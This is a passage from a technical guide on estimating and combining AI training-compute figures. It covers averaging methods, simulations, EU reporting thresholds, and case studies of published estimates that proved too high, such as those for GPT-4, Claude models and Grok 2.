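The ordinary average is 4 × 10^25, which is close to the log-scale average in this case. The gap is larger for estimates of 10^25 and 10^26. Their ordinary average is 5.5 × 10^25, much closer in ratio to the high estimate than to the low one, while their log-scale average is 3.2 × 10^25, a factor of 3.2 from each.

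If each estimate is within a factor of k, the error of the average depends on the correlation ρ between the estimates' errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are always the same.

ln k (combined) = ln k × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If both estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, their average is accurate to within a factor of 2.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is accurate to within a factor of 2.8, which is hardly better than one estimate alone. Averaging ten estimates with that correlation would still give a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.4 if their errors were independent.

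Two estimates can have correlated errors because they share an input. Suppose each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3, and both rely on an assumption that could be wrong by a factor of 2. The correlation is the assumption's share of the squared log error, which is (ln 2)² ÷ (ln 3)², or 0.4. The average of the two estimates is then uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

Erben and colleagues instead recommend that developers reporting to the EU use the harmonic mean of a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate. This is always lower than the log-scale average when the two estimates differ. For estimates of 7 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the harmonic mean is 9.5 × 10^24 and the log-scale average is 1.02 × 10^25, which puts them on opposite sides of the EU threshold. The log-scale average is the better choice because it does not favour the lower estimate.

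### Weighting a less precise estimate

A less precise estimate should get less weight. For independent estimates, the usual weight is 1 ÷ (ln k)², where k is the factor within which the estimate is expected to be correct. Suppose one estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of 3, and another is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of 10. Their weights are 0.83 and 0.19, or 81% and 19% of the total. Averaging the logarithms with these weights gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of 2.7. Including the second estimate raises the result by about a fifth and narrows the range only slightly.

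Weighting doesn't correct a bias. If a benchmark estimate is too high because the developer is unusually efficient, that correction has to come first.

When nobody knows how precise the estimates are, the weights are a judgement. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, combined two estimates of the yearly growth of AI computing, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight because a more detailed analysis supported it, and used 4.1-fold. They called the weighting subjective and published results for other weightings, which is good practice.

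### Running a simulation

A simulation is useful when the inputs have different ranges, when the calculation includes sums, or when one input has two distinct possibilities. The steps are:

1. Choose a 90% range for each input.
2. Draw a random value for each from a bell curve on a log scale. In a spreadsheet, the formula is `=LOGNORM.INV(RAND(), LN(low*high)/2, LN(high/low)/3.29)`.
3. Calculate training compute from the drawn values, and repeat 10,000 times.
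4. Sort the results. The 500th and 9,500th are the ends of the 90% interval, and the middle one is the estimate.

Some sources give ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile, as Epoch AI does for GPT-4.5's cluster. For these ranges, the formula uses 2.56 instead of 3.29.

The cost estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a good example, because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company trained the model with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

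| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Cost of the run | $30–50 million |
| Price per H100-hour | $2.20–3.10 |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit or 8-bit, with equal chances |
| Utilization if 16-bit | 30–50% of the 16-bit peak |
| Utilization if 8-bit | 17–35% of the 8-bit peak |

The result is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 3.8 × 10^25. About one draw in 1,000 is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

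That interval is too narrow because it leaves out doubts about what the reported cost covered and whether Anthropic got a discount. Adding an input for those doubts, centered on 1 and within a factor of 2, widens the interval to 1.0–5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. About one draw in 20 is now below the threshold. A simulation covers only the uncertainties included in its inputs, so the choice of inputs matters more than the number of draws.

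Changing one range at a time also helps show which has the most effect. To forecast how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning needed the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest model. They extended the range for this share down to 5%, although past values were mostly between 10% and 50%, because low values strongly affected the result. Their forecast for the end of 2028 was 103 to 306 models, with a median of 165.

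When a simulation covers two models that share an input, it should use the same random draw of that input for both. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's early reasoning models took an extra 1% to 30% of the compute used to train their base models, which it presumed were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A simulation of both GPT-4o and o1 should therefore use each draw of GPT-4o's compute as the base compute for o1 as well.

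### Two estimates from one leak

The leaked parameter and token counts for GPT-4 give 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The leaked hardware figures are 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days and 32 to 36% utilization, and their middle values give the same result:

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both sets of figures appear in a Twitter thread from 11 July 2023, since deleted, which Thompson (2023) reproduces on a reference page about GPT-4. A day earlier, Patel and Wong (2023) had offered the same kinds of details to paying subscribers in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, so the thread probably summarized their article.

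The utilization figure probably isn't independent either. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s perform 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.7 × 10^25 in 100 days. Dividing the parameter-based compute estimate by those totals gives 36% and 32%, the same range as in the leak. Whoever compiled the figures probably calculated utilization from the parameters and tokens, in which case the hardware formula just reproduces the parameter-based estimate.

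Even without the leaked utilization, the chip count and training time provide a weak check on the parameter estimate. At the usual utilization of 30–50%, they imply 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is compatible with that estimate. The check is stronger if different people supplied the chip count and the token count. They may have, since Patel and Wong wrote that their information came "from many sources", but outsiders can't confirm this.

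Repeating a figure adds no evidence for it. Erben and colleagues cite Patel and Wong for the chip count, Transformer attributes the chips and days to leaked data that SemiAnalysis analyzed, and Lee uses the same 90 to 100 days. Someone who counted these as separate confirmations would be far too confident in the figures.

The news site Semafor, which spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history, put GPT-4 at 1 trillion parameters, not 1.8 trillion. If the share of active parameters and the number of tokens were the same, training would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The leak also describes training on about 2 trillion more tokens to add vision, which would raise the main estimate by 15%.

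The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports that Epoch AI's researchers have used a range of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A reasonable summary of the evidence is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of 3. The agreement between the two formulas does not justify a narrower range.

### When estimates conflict

Two estimates within a factor of 3 will often differ by more than a factor of 3 from each other. If both ranges are right and the errors are independent, the gap should exceed this size only one time in ten:

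ln (gap) = √((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)²)

Two estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of 3 should differ by no more than a factor of 4.7. A larger gap suggests an error in at least one of them. The cause is more likely to be a mistake in a definition than bad luck, and the size of the gap can help identify the mistake.

| Gap | What to check |
|---|---|
| About 1.3 | Whether utilization includes recomputation |
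| About 2 | 8-bit or 16-bit peak speed; a datasheet speed that assumes sparsity; multiply-adds counted as one operation; rental or amortized cost |
| 2 to 7 | Whether one estimate leaves out post-training or the base model's pretraining |
| 6 to 32 | Total parameters in place of active ones |
| Over 100 | Company spending in place of the cost of one run |

If no mistake turns up and both estimates measure the same thing with uncertain inputs, their intervals were probably too narrow. It then makes sense to average the estimates and widen the interval around the average until it covers both.

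When two estimates rest on incompatible assumptions, it is better to report both and explain why they differ than to average them. For Composer 2.5, the two readings of Cursor's 85% share gave about 4 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Their geometric mean, 2.2 × 10^25, matches neither reading.

An impossible claim should get no weight in a combined estimate. xAI's "100 times" claim for Grok 4 is impossible if read literally. Averaging that reading with a hardware estimate of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP would give 10^27 FLOP, almost three times the hardware estimate.

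### Upper limits from available chips

An upper limit only rules out higher values, so averaging it with an estimate can wrongly raise the result. Suppose benchmark scores imply 6 × 10^25 FLOP within a factor of 5, and the developer's chips could have performed at most 10^26. The geometric mean of the two numbers is 7.7 × 10^25, which is higher than the benchmark estimate.

The correct method is to discard every simulated result above the limit. In this example, doing so lowers the estimate from 6 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The 90% interval, originally 1.2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, narrows to 1.0 × 10^25 to 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

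A limit should be treated this way only if it is calculated from generous inputs: all the developer's chips working on the run, for the longest possible time, at high utilization. For example, a run of 10^27 FLOP was physically possible for OpenAI in 2025, but unlikely because it would have occupied about half of the company's chips for months. High values like this should get less weight but should not be excluded.

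If the chip count is itself an estimate, the simulation should draw a new limit each time and discard the results that exceed it.

### Epoch AI's confidence classes

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence classes, which stand for 90% intervals.

| Class | Interval | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Reported figures, or only utilization assumed |
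| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Further gaps, such as unknown precision |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported chips and training time |

Epoch AI assigns the classes by judging how uncertain each assumption is. Each class covers compute, parameters and dataset size together, and reflects the least certain recorded value. An entry can therefore have a well-supported compute figure but a low-confidence class because someone guessed the number of tokens.

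The classes are also too coarse for some purposes. Epoch AI's method page gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate. Taken literally, that class puts GPT-4's compute anywhere from 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's, to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI uses different labels and classes the same GPT-4 estimate as "Low-precision". It labels the list's figure for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative", but the note on that figure gives a likely range of only 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

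The intervals are well calibrated if about 90% of them contain the true value. Epoch AI's method page reports no test of this. The closest evidence is its check of benchmark estimates against models with known compute. In the seven cases it lists, five estimates were within a factor of 3 and all were within a factor of 5. A factor of 3 would therefore be too narrow for benchmark estimates, and a factor of 10 looks cautious. But these were mostly open models similar to those used to fit the curves, so errors for closed models could be larger.

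A proper test would compare the classes with figures that developers disclosed after Epoch AI had made its estimates. It wouldn't need many cases. With 20 well-calibrated 90% intervals, about two should miss the disclosed figure, and five or more would miss by chance only about 4% of the time.

### What the EU asks of developers

Developers have records that outsiders lack, so the EU holds them to a much stricter standard. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines allow an error margin of 30% of the figure the developer reports, based on the developer's best judgement. Developers can use any method, but they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows the margin partly because some estimates must be made before training ends.

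The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market.

A 30% margin is hard to meet, even for an insider. The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its examples, which is at the top of the usual range. If the real figure were 35%, that assumption alone would use up the whole margin. Developers can measure their utilization instead of guessing it. The choice of method matters too. Erben and colleagues found that hardware and parameter estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they advise the EU to require both so that a large gap would prompt questions.

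The 6ND rule is usually accurate enough to stay within the margin, but the Commission's guidelines contain a mistake about when it is safe to use. A footnote allows developers to ignore attention if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the context length, when it should use the model's width instead of the number of parameters. Every large language model meets the Commission's condition, including Llama 3.1 405B at a context length of 131,072 tokens, where attention adds 67% to the 6ND figure.

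Even a compliant estimate near the threshold may not show whether the model exceeded it. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin.

### The chance of exceeding a threshold

An estimate and its factor k are enough to calculate the chance that a model is above a threshold:

z = 1.645 × ln(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ ln k

The chance is the share of a standard bell curve below z, which a spreadsheet gives as `=NORM.S.DIST(z, TRUE)`. For the combined estimate of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP within a factor of 2.8, and the EU threshold of 10^25:

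z = 1.645 × ln(3.5) ÷ ln(2.8) = 2.0

The chance is about 98%. For California's threshold of 10^26, z is −1.7 and the chance is about 5%.

| Estimate ÷ threshold | Within a factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 24% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 83% | 73% | 66% | 61% |
| 2 | 95% | 85% | 76% | 69% |
| 3 | over 99% | 95% | 87% | 78% |
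| 5 | over 99% | 99% | 95% | 87% |

When a model could have been trained in one of two ways, the chance that its compute exceeds a threshold is the average of the chances under each, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that GPT-5 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP within a factor of 3, which gives a 15% chance of exceeding 10^26, and a 10% chance that OpenAI built it on GPT-4.5, which would almost certainly put it above 10^26. The overall chance of exceeding 10^26 is then 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 23%.

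When there are many models, giving each one's probability of being above a threshold is more informative than classifying it as above or below. Epoch AI lists 33 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold and another 22 that are probably below it but could be above. If each of the 22 had an estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP within a factor of 10, about seven of them would be above the threshold.

Results above about 98% or below 2% deserve some suspicion. The formula assumes that the sources are honest and that nobody has confused two definitions, and those assumptions are wrong more often than one time in 50.

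### A template for reporting an estimate

A useful report lets a reader replace one input and recalculate. The right-hand column uses GPT-4 as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and scope | GPT-4, March 2023 version; text pretraining only |
| Estimate | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 90% interval | 7 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP (within a factor of 3) |
| Method | 6ND rule; hardware and time as a partial check |
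| Inputs from reports | 280 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens, 25,000 A100s, 90–100 days |
| Inputs assumed | None for the 6ND rule; 30–50% utilization for the check |
| Independence | All inputs probably trace to one leak |
| Left out | Vision training, which may add 15%; other post-training |
| Chance above 10^25 FLOP | 88% |
| Chance above 10^26 FLOP | 1% |
| What would change it | A parameter or token count from a separate source |
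| Date of the estimate | December 2026 |

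## Published estimates that proved badly wrong

Outsiders rarely learn how accurate their estimates were, because most developers never publish the real figures. In a few cases, a developer later disclosed a figure or an upper limit, or released the model's weights, or someone leaked details. These cases show which assumptions caused the largest errors.

### The Claude models of 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, Kaplan in an article on how to measure AI progress and McCandlish in a post on X. Many of the models under 10^26 FLOP took much less, and some of the models under it advanced the frontier. McCandlish wrote that people usually overestimate the compute Anthropic needs. According to LessWrong user backslashN, he later clarified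 that the figure includes post-training.

On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The subheading of EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) attributes to him the claim that leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, but the body of the article gives that number without a source. This figure is at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models, though it could be right for another company's largest model. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' figures, and he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do.

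Nesov's estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series is a better test, because he published his inputs. In December 2024, Anthropic said that a new group of Amazon data centers would provide five times the computing power used for its leading models at the time. Nesov took the new capacity to be 400,000 Trainium 2 chips, equal to about 250,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, so the earlier cluster would have been equal to 50,000. He then assumed three months of training with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization:

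50,000 × 90 × 86,400 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.40 = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Nesov thinks Anthropic's statement probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If so, his estimate was at least three times too high.

### Nesov's revision

After the disclosure, Nesov halved the number of chips and assumed 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones:

25,000 × 90 × 86,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Either change alone would have left the estimate at 1.5 × 10^26, still above Anthropic's limit.

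Nesov also had to reconsider the model's size. At his original ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter, 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 330 billion active parameters, half his earlier guess of 650 billion. A model that small would be so cheap to run that Anthropic's profit margin would be higher than reports suggest. He therefore lowered the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter, which makes the model larger for the same compute, and lowered the utilization he assumed for serving customers.

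| Assumption | Original | Revised | Effect on the compute estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 | Halves it |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit | 16-bit | Halves it |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 | None |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion | None; this follows from the compute and the ratio |
| Utilization when serving users | 60–70% | about 40% | None |

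The last three rows show why the error couldn't have been found from API prices. Processing a million input tokens costs Anthropic about $0.57 with the original size and 60% serving utilization, and about $0.59 with the revised size and 40% utilization, so both fit the $5 price equally well.

The revision is a guess fitted to the disclosure, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. Other changes would fit the disclosure nearly as well. Nesov kept 40% utilization for training, but DeepSeek-V3 reached only 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak. At that utilization, his original 50,000 H100s would have performed 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which closes most of the gap without changing the number of chips or the precision.

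Nesov has also lowered his forecast from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the larger model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027. The new forecast could be wrong too if the real mistake was something other than precision and chip count.

### What Anthropic left open

Anthropic gave no figure for any individual model, and "most" allows for exceptions. The most likely exceptions are the largest models. Nesov takes these to be Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and notes that both could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. He had earlier put the largest Claude model of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and he now uses 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5. A count of releases also weights small and large models equally. Anthropic's 2026 line-up included Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models as well as Fable, so most of the releases could be below 10^26 FLOP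 even if every Fable model was above it.

It is also unclear how Anthropic counted models that share a base. 机器之心 describes the limit as applying to a single training run. Nesov thinks Anthropic probably continues pretraining older models instead of always starting from scratch. If Anthropic counted only the added training, the totals would be higher under the usual definition. He also suspects that Opus 5 learned from the outputs of a larger Claude model, whose compute would not count under that definition. Models below the limit may therefore have depended on much larger runs.

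The disclosure doesn't directly test Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic released that model in 2025, but it may test the estimate indirectly. Nesov has guessed that Opus 4.8 uses the same pretrained base as Opus 4. If he is right, and Opus 4.8 took less than 10^26 FLOP in total, then the pretraining of Opus 4 did too. However, Anthropic changed its tokenizer between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which is evidence against a shared base. A value below 10^26 would not be surprising, because Epoch AI's likely range for Opus 4 starts at 5 × 10^25.

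Outsiders can't check Anthropic's statement, and the company has an interest in the subject because it wants lawmakers to use a compute threshold of 10^25. The disclosure supports its argument that a threshold of 10^26 misses capable models. McCandlish said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and that publishing the information disadvantaged it competitively. His two points are reasons to take the statement seriously, but they don't replace figures for each model.

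Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, 机器之心 reports. Anyone who assumed the best models of 2026 needed far more compute than those of 2024 would have overlooked this progress.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

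Anthropic had corrected an overestimate once before. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, described it as a 10^26 FLOP model. After Anthropic contacted him, he added a correction (reproduced in Willison, 2025) saying that the company did not class the model as a 10^26 FLOP one and put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

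The correction became public only through Mollick. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train* reports that it came from Anthropic's public relations staff, and that the company had not replied to a request for confirmation by publication.

The two parts of the correction are consistent, because 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, which is more than "a few tens of millions". Epoch AI later used the cost to estimate 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. By its central figure, Mollick's description was about three times too high.

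Mollick's figure of 10^26 was a small miss by the standards of this field, and partly a matter of rounding. On a log scale, any figure above 3.2 × 10^25 is closer to 10^26 than to 10^25, so Epoch AI's estimate would also round up to 10^26. Mollick's description was still misleading because it suggested the model was at California's legal threshold, when the best estimate is about a third of that.

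The likely mistake was to assume that a clearly better model must have come from a much larger training run. The model's pretraining loss suggests that it may share a base with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which case the improvement came from post-training. The cost would then also be somewhat uncertain, since Anthropic didn't specify whether its figure included the older base.

### The carbon footprint of an architecture search

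In a much older case, an error in computation combined with other errors. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the emissions of several language systems. Their largest estimate was 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. It was for a neural architecture search, in which Google's software trained and compared many candidate models to find a better design.

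Google had published the length of the search as 979 million training steps. Strubell and her colleagues converted this into time on eight Nvidia P100 chips, using a model that took 84 hours for 300,000 steps:

979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 × 84 = 274,120 hours

They then multiplied by the power the chips use, the data center's overhead and the average emissions of US electricity.

Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the search had actually emitted 3.2 tonnes. The estimate was 88 times too high.

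- **Computation** was 18.7 times too high. Google had searched with small stand-in models to save time, and the 84 hours were for a full-size one.
- **Energy per unit of computation** was about 4.7 times too high. Google's own chips needed less energy than P100s for the same work, and its data center had a lower overhead.

The assumed emissions per kilowatt-hour were almost exactly right, so they contributed nothing to the error.

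Strubell and her colleagues had a better figure available from Google, which had also reported that its smaller model took 10 hours for 300,000 steps on one of its own chips. That gives about 32,600 chip-hours for the search, and the 2021 paper reports 32,640 (200 chips running for 6.8 days). The estimate for the original hardware was therefore correct, and the error came from converting it to another chip using the training time of a larger model.

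Only the factor of 18.7 is an error in compute. An outsider who worked backwards from the emissions figure to FLOP could have overestimated compute by a factor of 88. Many news reports also mistakenly presented the 284 tonnes as the footprint of training one AI model. That figure was for a search, which is a set of experiments, so under the usual definition none of its compute counts towards the training compute of the final model.

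### GPT-4 and the 100 trillion parameters

The rumour about GPT-4's size had little evidence behind it. In August 2021, Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, based on his conversations with OpenAI. By early 2023, people were sharing charts on social media that showed GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the rumour in a January 2023 interview, two months before the model came out.

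OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count. The rumoured 100 trillion would be about 56 times too high if the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion total parameters is right, and 100 times too high if Semafor's figure of 1 trillion is.

Using the rumour to estimate compute would have made the error much worse. With the leaked 13 trillion tokens and every parameter active, the 6ND rule gives:

6 × 10^14 × (1.3 × 10^13) = 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP

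This is about 350 times the leak-based estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider without a token count might have assumed 20 tokens per parameter, as was common at the time, and calculated 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, which is about 55,000 times too high.

A rough hardware check would have ruled out both estimates. At 40% utilization, 25,000 A100s would take 79 years to supply even the lower amount of compute. The mistake was to treat a second-hand forecast about a future model as information about the finished model.

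### Grok 2's weights

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2, by contrast, has held up under a partial check. Epoch put the training compute at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, based on xAI's hardware and the length of the run. In August 2025, xAI released the weights, so anyone could count the parameters. The model has about 270 billion, of which about 115 billion are active.

The weights don't reveal the number of training tokens, but they do show how many the estimate requires:

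3.0 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.15 × 10^11) = 4.3 × 10^13 tokens

Training on 43 trillion tokens is plausible but high for a 2024 model. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3 that year, and about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout a year later. If xAI used 15 trillion, training Grok 2 took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of Epoch AI's figure. The estimate may therefore be too high, but probably not by more than a factor of three.

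Released weights can expose a serious error in a compute estimate. If Grok 2 had turned out to have only 10 billion active parameters, Epoch AI's estimate would have implied training on 500 trillion tokens, more than the estimated supply of high-quality text. Musk called the released model Grok 2.5, so it may not be exactly the version that Epoch AI assessed.

### The cases compared

| Case | Published figure | Later evidence | Size of the miss | Assumption at fault |
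|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 series (Nesov) | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Most Claude models of 2026 took under 10^26 | At least 3 times too high, if these models are among them | Probably the number of chips and the 8-bit speed |
| Leading models (Sacks) | 10^27 FLOP | The same | At least 10 times too high for most Claude models of 2026; untested for other companies | One figure for all leading models |
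| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Mollick) | 10^26 FLOP | A cost of a few tens of millions of dollars | About 3 times too high | A better model needs a larger run |
| Architecture search (Strubell and colleagues) | 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide | 3.2 tonnes | 18.7 times too high for computation, 88 times for emissions | Full-size models in the search |
| GPT-4 (rumour) | 100 trillion parameters | Leak of 1.8 trillion | 56 times too high | A forecast treated as fact |
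| Grok 2 (Epoch AI) | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 115 billion active parameters | None shown; possibly up to 3 times too high | None shown |

### Whether errors lean upward

Every estimate in the table that has been confirmed to be wrong was too high. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning was also too high, by a factor of 17 to 170. Some upward bias is unsurprising, because several of the easiest mistakes raise an estimate, such as counting total parameters, a whole cluster or a company's entire budget. Estimates based on a model's capability are also too high when its developer is unusually efficient. Fewer common mistakes lower an estimate, although leaving out post-training or a second data center can make it much too low.

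Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method is a fairer sample because nobody picked the cases for being wrong. It compared seven estimates with known compute, and five were too high. The estimates were too high by a factor of 1.4 on average (geometric mean). If errors in both directions were equally likely, five or more of the seven would be too high 23% of the time. The test is therefore consistent with a small upward bias or with none, and it covers only one method.

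The famous errors are an unrepresentative sample because large numbers attract more attention. The claim that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters spread widely, but it would have interested few people if the figure had been 20 billion. A search for well-known errors will therefore mostly find overestimates, even if low estimates are wrong just as often.

### Who provides the tests

Developers also choose which estimates to correct. Anthropic has publicly corrected estimates twice, and both times the figures were too high. The 2021 correction to the architecture search estimate came largely from Google, and its authors included all three researchers who had run the search. They had a clear reason to correct a figure that made their work look wasteful. A developer whose compute outsiders have underestimated may prefer to stay silent, especially if the real figure is above a legal threshold. However,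 xAI advertises the size of its training runs and would probably object to a low estimate.

Balanced errors can look one-sided if developers are more willing to correct overestimates than underestimates. Suppose outsiders publish 200 estimates, each accurate to within a factor of 3 and equally likely to be too high or too low. About 30 will be more than twice the true value, and another 30 will be less than half of it. If developers correct half of the high ones and a tenth of the low ones, the public will see 15 overestimates and 3 underestimates.

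Anthropic's 2026 disclosure of "under 10^26 FLOP" could reveal only overestimates, such as 3 × 10^26. If a Claude model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a guess of 5 × 10^24 would be 18 times too low but still consistent with the disclosure. The 2025 correction was more informative because it gave a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, which also implies a rough minimum for compute.

Nesov's estimate was three times too high, but dividing every estimate by three would be a mistake. Anthropic believes it is more efficient than its competitors, so a correction based on its models could make estimates for other companies too low. OpenAI published its pretraining losses in 2026 but not the FLOP behind them, so the estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have never been tested in the same way.
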